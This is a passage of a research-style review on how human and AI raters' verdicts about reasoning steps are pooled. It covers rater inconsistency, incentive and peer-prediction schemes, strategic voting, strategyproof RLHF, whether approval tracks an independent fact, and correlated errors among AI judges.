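Even raters who do the work themselves can give verdicts that carry little information. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked at two datasets in which people rated AI responses or the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two wordings of essentially the same request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

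In the harm dataset, removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. The inconsistency therefore wasn't only random variation around a shared opinion.

A flipped label isn't necessarily correct, though. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. Their data also concern harm, on which people may have no settled opinion. Raters could be more consistent when judging whether a reasoning step follows from the one before.

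Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains all the contradictions, because they persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items. They suggest showing raters some items twice to find out how stable their verdicts are. This would catch raters who answer at random but not those who approve everything, since their verdicts would never change.

### Relying on other people to look

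Economists have studied a reason for carelessness that gets stronger as panels grow. If looking takes effort and other people are voting too, each rater is tempted to leave the work to them. Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2017), in *Voting with endogenous information acquisition*, give the condition under which looking pays in a majority vote where those who don't look simply guess:

(x − 1/2) × P(the vote is decisive) ≥ c / M.

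Here *x* is the chance of being right after looking, *c* is the cost of looking, and *M* is what a correct group decision is worth to the rater. A vote is decisive if the others are evenly split.

Suppose *x* is 0.7, looking takes effort worth 50 cents, and each rater values a correct decision at $10. On a panel of three where the other two look, they split with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Looking is therefore worth $10 × 0.2 × 0.42 = 84 cents, so all three look, and the panel is right 78% of the time. On a panel of eleven, the chance that the other ten split evenly is highest when they all guess, at 24.6%. Looking is therefore worth at most 49 cents, so nobody looks, and the panel is right only half the time.

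The effect is usually smaller if raters can choose how carefully to check. In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem with Information Acquisition*, Chen (2021) finds that each member gathers less information as the committee grows, with the amount tending to zero in the limit. A larger committee can still gather more information in total because it has more members.

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory. Groups chose between red and blue, and each member could buy a hint about the right colour before voting. When the hints were perfectly reliable, larger groups did worse, as predicted. When the hints were unreliable, people bought more of them than the theory predicted, and larger groups generally did better. Reading an argument is more like buying an unreliable hint, so free-riding might be a modest problem for raters.

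But the participants in that experiment earned money when their group was right. Paid raters usually earn the same whatever the panel decides, so apart from conscience or pride in the work, *M* is close to zero. The condition then fails for a panel of any size, even a single rater. Developers who want effort have to reward it separately.

### Paying for effort

The simplest method is to mix in test steps whose correct labels the developer already knows, and make pay or future work depend on how raters label them. Suppose checking a step costs a rater 10 cents' worth of effort, one step in ten is a test, and half the test steps are flawed. Suppose also that checking raises the chance of labeling a test step correctly from 0.5 to 0.7. To cover the effort of checking, the bonus for each correct test label must be at least 0.10 / (0.1 × 0.2) = $5. If careful raters are right 90% of the time,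 $2.50 is enough. The threat of losing a steady source of work may cost the developer less than either bonus.

Raters' test scores depend heavily on the mix of sound and flawed steps. If four in five test steps are sound, a rater who approves everything scores 80% and a careful rater with accuracy 0.7 scores 70%. The test would then reward raters who don't check the steps and might exclude those who do. A developer can avoid this by including more flawed steps and scoring raters separately on sound and flawed ones.

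Chatbots weaken these tests. Xu and Malkin note that language models pass the usual attention and comprehension checks, arguably more reliably than people. A rater who consults a chatbot will also pass any test the chatbot can solve. Harder tests would help, but they need labels the developer trusts, and there may be few such labels for open-ended reasoning.

Without known answers, the developer can compare raters with each other. Paying them whenever they agree would be a mistake, because two raters who approve everything always agree, while two careful raters with accuracy 0.7 agree on only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of steps.

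Peer prediction avoids this by paying only for agreement beyond chance. In one version, the developer pays each of two raters one unit if they give the same verdict on the same step, and subtracts one unit if one rater's verdict on a second step matches the other's verdict on a third. If half of all steps are sound, careful raters match 58% of the time on the same step and 50% of the time on different ones, so they each earn 0.08 units on average. Raters who approve everything match every time in both comparisons and earn nothing. To cover 10 cents of effort, a unit must be worth at least $1.25.

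One of this scheme's two gaps is that default approval can persist even though it pays badly. If everyone else approves by default, a rater who starts looking at the steps still earns nothing, because their verdicts match the others' equally often on the same step and on different steps.

The other gap is more serious, because raters can earn more by coordinating on something that varies from step to step but has nothing to do with soundness. If they all approve only the steps that are longer than average, their verdicts match every time on the same step and half the time on different steps. They then earn 0.5 units, over six times as much as careful raters. Raters who all consult the same chatbot would earn about as much if it approves half the steps.

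Including a few items with known answers helps with both gaps. A rater who is careful when the others aren't can then earn something for it, and comparing ratings with the known answers shows when raters share a habit that doesn't track whether the reasoning is sound. This check won't catch a chatbot that gets the test items right but fails on others.

### Voting against one's own judgment

Raters who look carefully and all want the right result may still have a reason to misreport what they saw. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) analysed a model in which all voters want the better of two outcomes. They found that sincere voting by everyone is not a Nash equilibrium, because at least one voter could do better by changing their vote if the others stayed sincere.

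A rater's vote matters only when it is decisive, and the fact that it is decisive is evidence about the step. For example, three lenient raters might each approve 95% of sound steps and 60% of flawed ones, with half of all steps flawed. A rater who sees no flaw should then put the probability that the step is sound at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%.

But this rater's vote changes the result only if the other two disagree with each other, meaning one saw a flaw and the other didn't. With raters this lenient, seeing a flaw multiplies the odds that the step is flawed by 8. Seeing none multiplies them by about 0.63, and two raters, including this one, saw none. The odds are therefore 8 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 3.2 to 1, which is a 76% probability that the step is flawed, so the rater should vote to reject it despite having seen nothing wrong.

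If only one rater reasons like this, the panel's accuracy rises from 67% to 77%, because one objection from the other two is now enough to reject a step. If all three do it, they reject everything and are right half the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that the reasoning can't be universal, because it assumes that the other voters are sincere.

The voting rule causes the problem in this example. A majority requires two objections, although one objection from a lenient rater is already strong evidence. If the developer instead rejects a step whenever anyone objects, each rater does best to vote sincerely, and the panel is right 82% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann say that, in general, carefully adjusting the rule can make sincere voting rational again. *Sincere Voting in Large Elections* (Acharya and Meirowitz, 2014) reports that in the standard model of a large majority vote,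 sincere voting is rational only in the special case where voters' evidence is equally reliable whichever alternative is correct.

If one objection is enough to reject a step, approval must be unanimous. This rule works with three lenient raters but not with six. With six, a rater who sees a flaw is decisive only if the other five approve. Those five approvals multiply the odds that the step is sound by (0.95/0.60)^5, or about 10, which outweighs the factor of 8 by which seeing the flaw lowers them. The rater should therefore approve the step and suppress the objection, even though the rule was designed to keep flawed steps out.

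In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) made this argument about juries that must be unanimous to convict. In their model, strategic jurors can make it common both to convict innocent defendants and to acquit guilty ones, and the chance of convicting an innocent defendant may rise as the jury gets larger. This contradicts the usual view that unanimity protects innocent defendants but acquits more guilty ones.

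Defenders of unanimity reply that the model omits features of real juries. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds either the possibility of a mistrial or limited communication between jurors. Under general conditions, sincere voting is then an equilibrium, and unanimity does better than any other rule. Sun and colleagues send split cases to senior reviewers, which is somewhat like declaring a mistrial. A lone objection leads to a second look instead of deciding the case, so a rater has less reason to suppress it.

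Defenders of majority voting can also reply that majority decisions keep improving as the number of voters grows, even when voters are strategic, because voters depart from their own evidence in a way that makes good use of it. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed this in 1997, as Bhattacharya and colleagues recount.

People may not often reason this way. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports that strategic voting occurs in the laboratory, but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts. Dietrich and Spiekermann add that many voters care about being sincere, and that even a slight concern for sincerity can outweigh strategic motives in a large group, because a single vote is rarely decisive. To vote strategically, crowd raters would also need to know the size of the panel and the voting rule, which a developer has no need to tell them. For ordinary rating work, carelessness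 looks like a bigger danger than strategic voting.

### Raters who want to steer the model

A rater with strong views might care more about how the trained model behaves than about accuracy. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which developers fit a reward model to raters' comparisons and then train a model to score well on it. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do.

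One of their examples, recast here in terms of writing styles, shows how misreporting works. One rater values only rigour and the other only brevity. Style A scores 0.5 on both, while style B scores 0.75 on rigour and 0 on brevity. The developer wants the style with the highest total value to the two raters. If both are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. But the first rater can pretend to dislike brevity as much as they like rigour. A's apparent total then falls to 0.5, so B wins. The first rater gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second gets nothing.

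Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that existing methods are open to this kind of manipulation. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can destroy almost all the value that one of these methods would otherwise give the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

Making a method fully strategyproof has its own drawback: with *k* raters, it can achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average value. The proof uses a form of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. Under this form of the theorem, any strategyproof voting rule either always follows one particular voter or only ever chooses between two fixed options. That voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the two options may be nearly worthless to everyone.

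Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by adding assumptions and using medians. Suppose five raters would like the weight on rigour to be 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. If the developer takes the mean, the last rater can raise the weight from 5.4 to 9 by reporting 27. The median is 5 whether this rater reports 9 or 27. The rater could change it only by reporting less than 5, which would move it further from 9.

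Their algorithm estimates how much each rater values each feature, then takes the median across raters for each one. It chooses the behaviour that does best under pessimistic assumptions about what remains uncertain. This method is approximately strategyproof. The most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. With many raters and enough comparisons from each, the chosen behaviour's average value also approaches the best possible.

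The guarantee assumes that raters' values are a weighted sum of known features, that each rater's comparisons cover the possible behaviours well, and that the model can combine any level of one feature with any level of the others. The last assumption is doubtful for reasoning, because a model can't always make a proof both more rigorous and shorter.

All these results concern preferences, and the standard of success is how well the model satisfies the raters on average. Soundness is a different standard, because a step can be flawed even if every rater would like the model to take it. For example, majority rule between two options is strategyproof, since a rater can never help their preferred option by voting for the other one. But a rater who likes an argument's conclusion may want the panel to approve the argument even if it is flawed, and majority rule gives that rater no reason to mention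 a flaw.

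## The view that approval has no independent fact to track

Good incentives can get raters to examine a step of reasoning and report what they really think. On the most sceptical view of pooled approval, there may be no further fact about whether the step is acceptable, because that depends partly on whether people endorse it. When raters disagree, perhaps none of them is mistaken. If so, there is no correct answer that a larger panel could help a developer find, and the aim of pooling verdicts is to represent the raters fairly.

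### Reasoning that no proof checker settles

This view is implausible for arithmetic but much more plausible for ordinary argument. Suppose a model writes that a road toll cut traffic in one city, so a toll will probably cut traffic in another city of the same size. No rule of logic decides whether the cities are similar enough for the analogy, whether the second city's better railway matters, or whether "probably" is cautious enough. Two raters can know the same facts and still disagree. A defender of the view would say that an analogy is close enough if competent readers accept it, much as a sentence is grammatical if competent speakers accept it.

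Even mathematics offers some support for this view. After 50 runs, the computer test for prime numbers has an error rate below one in 10^30, but mathematicians still don't count it as proof. Weber (2015) recounts in *Proof as a cluster concept in mathematical practice* that the philosopher Don Fallis looked for a good reason why, and found that each candidate also rules out something mathematicians accept. The test doesn't give certainty, but neither do published proofs, since some contain errors. It doesn't explain why the number is prime, but proofs that check every case one by one don't explain much either. If no such reason separates the test from a proof, the line between them could be partly a convention.

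Weber suggests that "proof" is a cluster concept, meaning that typical proofs share several features but no single feature is essential. For example, a typical proof is convincing, a reader can fill in its gaps, and mathematicians have accepted it through a formal review. On this view, endorsement is one part of what makes something a proof.

### The reply from jury theorists

Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that when logicians vote on whether an argument is valid, logical facts make their verdicts right or wrong. The sceptical view therefore fails for any step that is supposed to follow strictly from earlier ones.

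They also argue that people can track a standard society has constructed, provided it existed before the vote. A court's rules on when a precedent applies are a human invention, but a rater can still misapply them. A rater can also misapply a developer's written instructions, such as Lightman and colleagues' rule that a reader must be able to verify a step easily.

Dietrich and Spiekermann concede that matters of taste may have no correct answer, but they think the problem in politics is more often an ambiguous question. This seems true of rating too. A rater asked whether the toll analogy is acceptable could be judging whether it persuades them, whether it would persuade a transport economist, or whether conclusions drawn this way usually turn out to be true.

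The last question has an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. A developer could collect a thousand predictions by analogy and count how many came true. One false prediction wouldn't show that the reasoning behind it was bad, because the evidence available at the time may have been inconclusive. But the success rate over many predictions is a fact that raters can get right or wrong.

Raters can agree on how often a certain kind of prediction comes true and still disagree about whether that is often enough to approve it. If such predictions come true 85% of the time, a rater who demands 80% will approve them and one who demands 95% won't. The sceptics seem right that no independent fact sets the threshold, but there does seem to be one about the success rate. A developer could separate the two by asking raters how likely the conclusion is, then choosing the threshold openly.

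### Experts who apply different standards

Experts can disagree about whether a proof is valid even in elementary mathematics, where one would most expect a shared standard. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure ones to accept it. When the researchers showed those who had accepted the proof a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, most kept their verdict. Inglis and colleagues concluded that contemporary mathematicians have no single standard of validity.

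In *Mathematical proof*, the philosopher Marcus Giaquinto (2016) argues that the data don't support the conclusion that there is probably no objective standard. People can disagree because some of them misapply a standard they all share. There is some reason to suspect that this happened in the study, since those who accepted the proof were less confident than those who rejected it. Giaquinto still thinks the study exposes a major weakness in the philosopher Jodi Azzouni's attempt to explain why mathematicians agree so well about proofs.

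Weber's survey of 108 mathematicians rules out overlooked errors as an explanation for their disagreement, because Weber told them to assume that every statement and calculation was correct and to judge only the type of reasoning. They agreed almost completely about a typical proof. They also agreed that a student's argument that the square of every odd number is odd because this holds for 1, 3 and 5 was not a proof. But they disagreed about arguments with only some of the features in the cluster.

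Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found the same pattern when they asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, report that over 98% accepted each of two textbook proofs and everyone rejected an argument from examples. But only 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof, and 39% accepted a purely visual one.

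The mathematicians in Weber and Czocher's study also knew that many colleagues might disagree with their verdicts, and they thought the verdicts depended on context. This is better evidence of differing standards than the split itself, because people who think they have found a mistake don't usually say that their verdict depends on context.

Even one person's standard can vary with who they think wrote the argument. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether the supposed author was a mathematician or a student. Perhaps they let a colleague skip a step that a student would have to spell out. Instructions for rating AI reasoning rarely specify whether to judge the model as a colleague or as a student.

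Opinions can differ even more about qualities other than validity. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) showed 112 mathematicians a short proof that the editors of a well-known anthology had called "simply the best". The mathematicians rated how well 20 adjectives described it. Four of these, "careful", "meticulous", "precise" and "rigorous", together measured precision. Of the three groups that emerged, one with 51 members rated the proof high on precision, while the other two, with 61 members in total, rated it low. Their ratings on the four adjectives were consistent with one another, so the mathematicians were not just answering at random.

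Such disagreement isn't inevitable. In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) asked 38 mathematicians to compare how explanatory several proofs of the same proposition were, and found an extremely high level of agreement. Comparing proofs instead of grading them may have helped, because a strict grader and a lenient one can easily agree about which of two proofs is more explanatory.

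Neither agreement nor disagreement settles whether there is a fact to get right. Inglis and Aberdein note that mathematicians could all be wrong in the same way or disagree about something factual. Löwe (2022) makes a related point about Cohen's kappa in *Measuring the Agreement of Mathematical Peer Reviewers*, using a simple model in which reviewers reject a paper either because they find an error or because they think it isn't interesting enough. Löwe shows that even if the reviewers could detect every error, kappa would not reveal that ability.

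The same formula applies to raters. Suppose a fifth of all arguments are flawed. Each rater on one panel misses half of the flawed arguments but approves every sound one. Each rater on another panel rejects every flawed argument, but also rejects a fifth of the sound ones as a matter of taste. If the raters judge independently, both panels have a kappa of 0.44. A developer who saw only this figure couldn't tell poor detection from differences in taste.

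### What a large sample estimates

If raters differ because their standards differ, the share who approve still estimates something real, namely the share of some population that would approve. With *n* randomly chosen raters and a true share *s*, the estimate has a standard error of

√(s(1 − s)/n).

If Weber and Czocher's 94 mathematicians had been a random sample, the 62% who accepted the computer-assisted proof would put the share among all mathematicians at roughly 52% to 72%. A sample of 10,000 would narrow the range to about one percentage point either side of 62%. Under Condorcet's premises, 62% approval in a very large panel also means that the argument is almost certainly sound, but on the sceptical view it means only that about 62% of people approve.

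Condorcet's theorem applies here, but rather trivially, because the "correct" verdict is defined as whatever most of the population thinks. If 62% approve, a randomly chosen rater gives the "correct" verdict with probability 0.62, and random sampling makes the raters independent. The majority verdict of 11 raters then matches the population's about 80% of the time, and that of 101 raters about 99%. No item can be misleading, because if a persuasive phrase leads 70% of readers to approve, approval is the "correct" verdict. The theorem's premises are easy to satisfy because its conclusion is no longer about whether the reasoning is sound.

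The result depends on who is in the sample. Suppose 60% of applied mathematicians and 30% of pure mathematicians would accept an argument. On a large panel with equal numbers of each, 45% accept it, so the panel rejects the argument. If three-quarters of the panel are applied mathematicians, 52.5% accept it and the argument passes. The two panels represent different populations, and neither has made a mistake.

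Davies and colleagues found that expertise affects how people rank explanations of proof. They collected 175 short explanations of what mathematicians mean by proof, then had 29 mathematicians and 10 people without advanced mathematics compare them in pairs. They fitted the Bradley-Terry model to each group's choices, as developers do with preference data. When they split the mathematicians at random into two halves, the halves' scores had a typical correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.39 for the other group. Another sample of mathematicians would therefore probably produce a fairly similar ranking. A general crowd would not be a good substitute, since the two groups' scores had a correlation of 0.54.

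Weighting by estimated competence can do harm in this situation. If a quarter of the raters consistently apply a stricter standard, Dawid and Skene's method will treat many of their objections as errors and give those raters less influence. A developer who wants to represent opinion should instead weight each group by its share of the population. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that their raters represent the population whose preferences the model should follow, which is a big assumption when raters are paid and come from one or two platforms.

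### What a reward model computes when raters differ

A developer who trains a reward model on comparisons has chosen a voting rule, perhaps without realising it. Siththaranjan and colleagues, cited by Kleine Buening and colleagues, showed that standard preference training implicitly uses the Borda count. Under it, each rater gives an option one point for every rival they rank below it, and the option with the most points wins.

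The link is easiest to see when raters compare every pair of responses equally often. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model then predicts as many wins for each response as it actually had, so responses with more wins get higher scores. A response's total wins across all raters are its Borda count.

Suppose a model offers three versions of the argument about the road toll. Version A states the conclusion without caveats, B adds a caveat about the railway, and C has so many caveats that it concludes almost nothing. Three raters dislike hedging, so they prefer A to B and B to C. Two cautious raters prefer B to C and C to A.

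| Version | Wins among the three raters | Wins among the two raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no caveat | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B, one caveat | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C, many caveats | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Three of the five raters prefer A to each of the other versions, but B gets the highest score. If the developer had left C out of the data, A would have beaten B by 3 to 2. The trained model's level of caution can therefore depend on which other responses the developer included.

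B may well be the fairest choice, since nobody ranks it last, but the developer never decided to use this rule. Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision.

Another approach is to keep track of which raters hold which view. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) trains a model to predict each rater's verdict. The developer then specifies a jury, for example half pure and half applied mathematicians, and the system predicts that jury's verdict. This makes the choice of jury visible, though no easier.

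More recent methods differ in what they count as fair. Kleine Buening and colleagues aim for the highest average value across raters, while an earlier method, MaxMin-RLHF, aims for the highest value for the worst-off group. Suppose 80 raters value one style of argument at 10 and the other 20 value it at 0, while all 100 value a second style at 6. The first style has the higher average, 8 against 6, but the second is better for the worst-off group. Both methods make sense for deciding how cautious a model should be, but not for arithmetic, where a minority who think that 7 × 8 = 54 have no claim to be represented.

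### Telling a missed error from a different standard

A developer can find out why a panel is split by showing the raters who approved a step the error that others claim to have found. If they withdraw their approval, they probably share the objectors' standard and missed the error. If they reply that they saw the problem and it doesn't matter, their standard is different. The step in which a model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" could produce either response. A rater who missed the phrase will probably withdraw approval, while one who noticed it and worked out the intended meaning may not.

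Suppose 70 of 100 raters approve a step and 30 object. If 60 of the 70 withdraw their approval once they see the objection, the original majority is poor evidence that the step was sound. If only five withdraw, the new split of 65 to 35 is better treated as an estimate of opinion. The objectors should also see the best reply to their objection, because objections can be mistaken too. The annotator who failed a solution over a blank line might well have reconsidered after seeing such a reply.

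This test applies a common belief about mathematics. Löwe writes that mathematicians may disagree at first about whether a proof is correct, but most people expect them to agree after enough effort and discussion. In the 2013 study by Inglis and colleagues, those who had accepted the calculus proof usually still accepted it after seeing an objection, which suggests a difference in standards.

Stubbornness would produce the same result, however. A developer can check for it by including steps with undeniable errors, such as a wrong multiplication. If nearly everyone who approved those steps withdraws their approval, stubbornness is unlikely to explain why they stand firm elsewhere. Raters may also give in too easily, so the developer should add confident objections to steps known to be sound. If 30% of raters withdraw their approval after a bogus objection, a withdrawal rate of 35% after a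 real one means little.

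## How far raters make the same mistakes

If raters share a standard, the value of a large panel depends mostly on how often they miss the same errors. Researchers have measured this many times for AI raters. The average error correlation in a panel usually falls between 0.2 and 0.6, so even an infinitely large panel would be worth only about two to five independent votes. There is almost no direct evidence about people who judge arguments.

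### Nine AI judges worth two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On the main dataset, each model read 1,000 pairs of statements and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The task is a bit like judging whether one step of an argument follows from another. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

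Individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of pairs. The average error correlation between two judges was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs, while the expected number for independent judges is less than one.

Kohli then simulated nine judges who vote independently but have the same individual weaknesses as the real ones, such as confusing two particular labels or doing worse on pairs that divided the annotators. The simulated judges' majority vote was right about 94% of the time. The real judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge and 67.5% for the average one. Taking a vote is therefore about 4.5 points more accurate than picking a judge at random, but it gives almost no improvement to a developer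 who already knows which judge is best.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of those, an error rate of 9.1%. With independent judges, the rate would have been about 0.02%. A developer who keeps only unanimous labels would therefore be wrong to treat them as practically certain.

Weighting the judges' votes hardly helped. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each judge's accuracy from its agreement with the others, lowered the panel's accuracy to 70.7%. Weights based on each judge's measured accuracy raised it to 72.2%. Kohli found similar results on three other datasets, and neither method closed more than 11% of the gap in accuracy between the real majority and a majority of independent judges.

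| Task | Effective votes | Majority | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one statement imply another? (main dataset) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same question on other texts | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which of two explanations is more plausible? | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two AI responses is better? | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

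Kohli concludes that accuracy is limited by the judges, not the pooling rule. That may be too strong. A third rule, which took the error correlations into account, raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on the AI responses but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on the explanations. Kohli did not test Ising models, which Balasubramanian and colleagues used to beat a simple majority by about ten points or more. Kohli's results are strong evidence against weighting judges one by one, but weaker evidence against modelling their shared errors.

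### What the answer key can hide

Kohli's answer key for the first three tasks is a majority vote of 100 people, so it can't reveal errors that most people share, and judges who make those errors are scored as correct.

The key can also make judges look less accurate than they are. Of the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of pairs on which annotators disagreed most. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's "wrong" label. In some of these cases, the judges may have applied a different standard rather than made an error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes a similar problem on a multiple-choice benchmark, where some apparent shared errors among 37 models were due to flaws in the test.

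Two of Kohli's results suggest that ambiguity is not the main explanation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. The comparison of AI responses, whose answer key does not come from polling 100 people, gave an even higher error correlation of 0.44.

Kohli also estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. This implies an error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, well below that of the AI judges. But the estimate draws ten labels for each item from the pool of 100, so it treats the annotators as interchangeable and ignores their individual habits. The comparison also favours people because the answer key is their own most popular answer, so by definition no item can mislead most of them.

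### Better models share more of their errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on questions with three wrong options, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. For 349 models on questions that mostly had nine wrong options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

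Models from the same company or with the same architecture made the same mistakes more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues also showed that using one model's answers as the answer key inflates the scores of models less accurate than it, because the mistakes they share with it count as correct.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two responses. Five small open-weight models were right 66% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.20. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right between 91% and 93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56. Their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes, and their majority was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than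 one of them alone.

Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of that high correlation. Suppose two models are each right 95% of the time and err independently, but 3% of the key's labels are wrong. Both models will usually be marked wrong on the mislabelled items, so their measured error correlation will be about 0.33 although the true correlation is zero. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors made little difference to the results for their weaker judges, which make many mistakes of their own. The same check would be more informative for the strong judges, because a few bad labels could make up a large share of their apparent errors.

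*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) comes closest to measuring approval of reasoning. Li and Hai collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on factual claims, computer programs, answers to trick questions and worked solutions to grade-school maths problems. They planted one arithmetic error in half of the maths solutions, so the answer key for the maths solutions doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

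Open-weight models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.6 on the tasks where it could be estimated. A latent correlation is the correlation between the hidden scores assumed to lie behind the votes, and it is higher than the error correlation. For raters who are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.37, close to Kohli's 0.39.

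Li and Hai score a panel by adding the share of sound items it rejects to the share of flawed items it approves, so lower is better and approving everything scores 1. On the maths solutions, panels of 25 models scored 0.92, slightly worse than the 0.90 for panels of three. Many of the small models could barely do the task when they had to answer in one word, so there was little knowledge to pool. On the other three tasks, panels of 25 scored 0.05 to 0.07 better than panels of three.

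### Agreement without knowledge

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave yes-or-no questions to five open-weight models and pooled 25 answers from each. They tried five pooling rules: a majority vote, the most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, votes weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular answer. No rule consistently beat a single answer from one model.

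Three of the question sets, on general facts, common sense and future events, had only 100 questions each, so the study could have missed gains of a few points. The fourth had only 35 questions, from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark whose makers kept only questions that leading models had failed. Single answers to these were right 10% to 28% of the time, depending on the model. Pooling could hardly have helped on a set made up almost entirely of misleading questions, so this result is weak evidence about an ordinary mix of arguments.

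Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. Shared knowledge can't explain this, because the strings had no correct answers, so the models must have similar habits of guessing.

The results with random strings suggest that AI raters may agree for no good reason when they have no idea whether a step is sound. The developer would then miss the warning that a split panel would give. It is unclear how often this happens with real steps, since choosing a letter after a random string is very unlike checking an argument.

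### Where agreement does pick out right answers

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports a much better result for voting. Four models from different developers each solve a problem without seeing each other's work. From twelve solutions written by one of these models, the method then picks one whose final answer has the most support from the four. Liu compared this with a majority vote among the twelve solutions and with four reward models trained to score mathematical solutions.

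| Method of choosing | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of one model's twelve answers | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Best reward model on each benchmark | 95.6% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| Agreement among four models | 96.6% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 35.9% |

Agreement required no training and matched or beat every reward model. Its lead over the best one could have been due to chance on MATH-500 and GPQA, and was only one problem out of 30 on AIME 2025. It beat the weaker reward models more clearly. However, the method compares only final answers and does not check the reasoning.

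The result is still puzzling. If voting worked better in Liu's study, low error correlation can't be the reason, because the errors of Liu's models were more correlated than those of Kohli's judges. Models from different families had an average error correlation of 0.47, so four of them are worth only 1.7 independent votes.

### Wrong answers can scatter, wrong verdicts can't

The kind of answer may explain the difference. A maths problem has many possible wrong answers, so three models that are all wrong may give three different ones. In a yes-or-no vote, everyone who is wrong votes the same way.

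Liu derives a formula that separates how often raters are wrong together from how often they give the same wrong answer. Each item has its own level of difficulty, which sets every rater's chance of being right on it. Across items, this chance follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with average *a* and a spread that produces error correlation *r*. A rater who is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer with probability *s*. The chance that all *M* raters agree on that wrong answer is then

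s^M × Π ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), with *j* running from 0 to M − 1 and k = 1/r − 1.

The product is the probability that all the raters are wrong, and s^M is the probability that they all choose the same wrong answer. A yes-or-no vote has only one wrong answer, so *s* is 1.

Take four raters with an accuracy of 0.8 and an error correlation of 0.26. Then *k* is 2.85 and the product is

0.20 × 0.41 × 0.53 × 0.61 = 0.026.

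The first of the four raters is wrong 20% of the time. When the first is wrong, the second is wrong 41% of the time, and the error rate keeps rising for each later rater when all the earlier ones are wrong. In a yes-or-no vote, all four therefore approve a flawed step or reject a sound one on 2.6% of items. Four independent raters, each wrong 20% of the time, would do so on 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of items.

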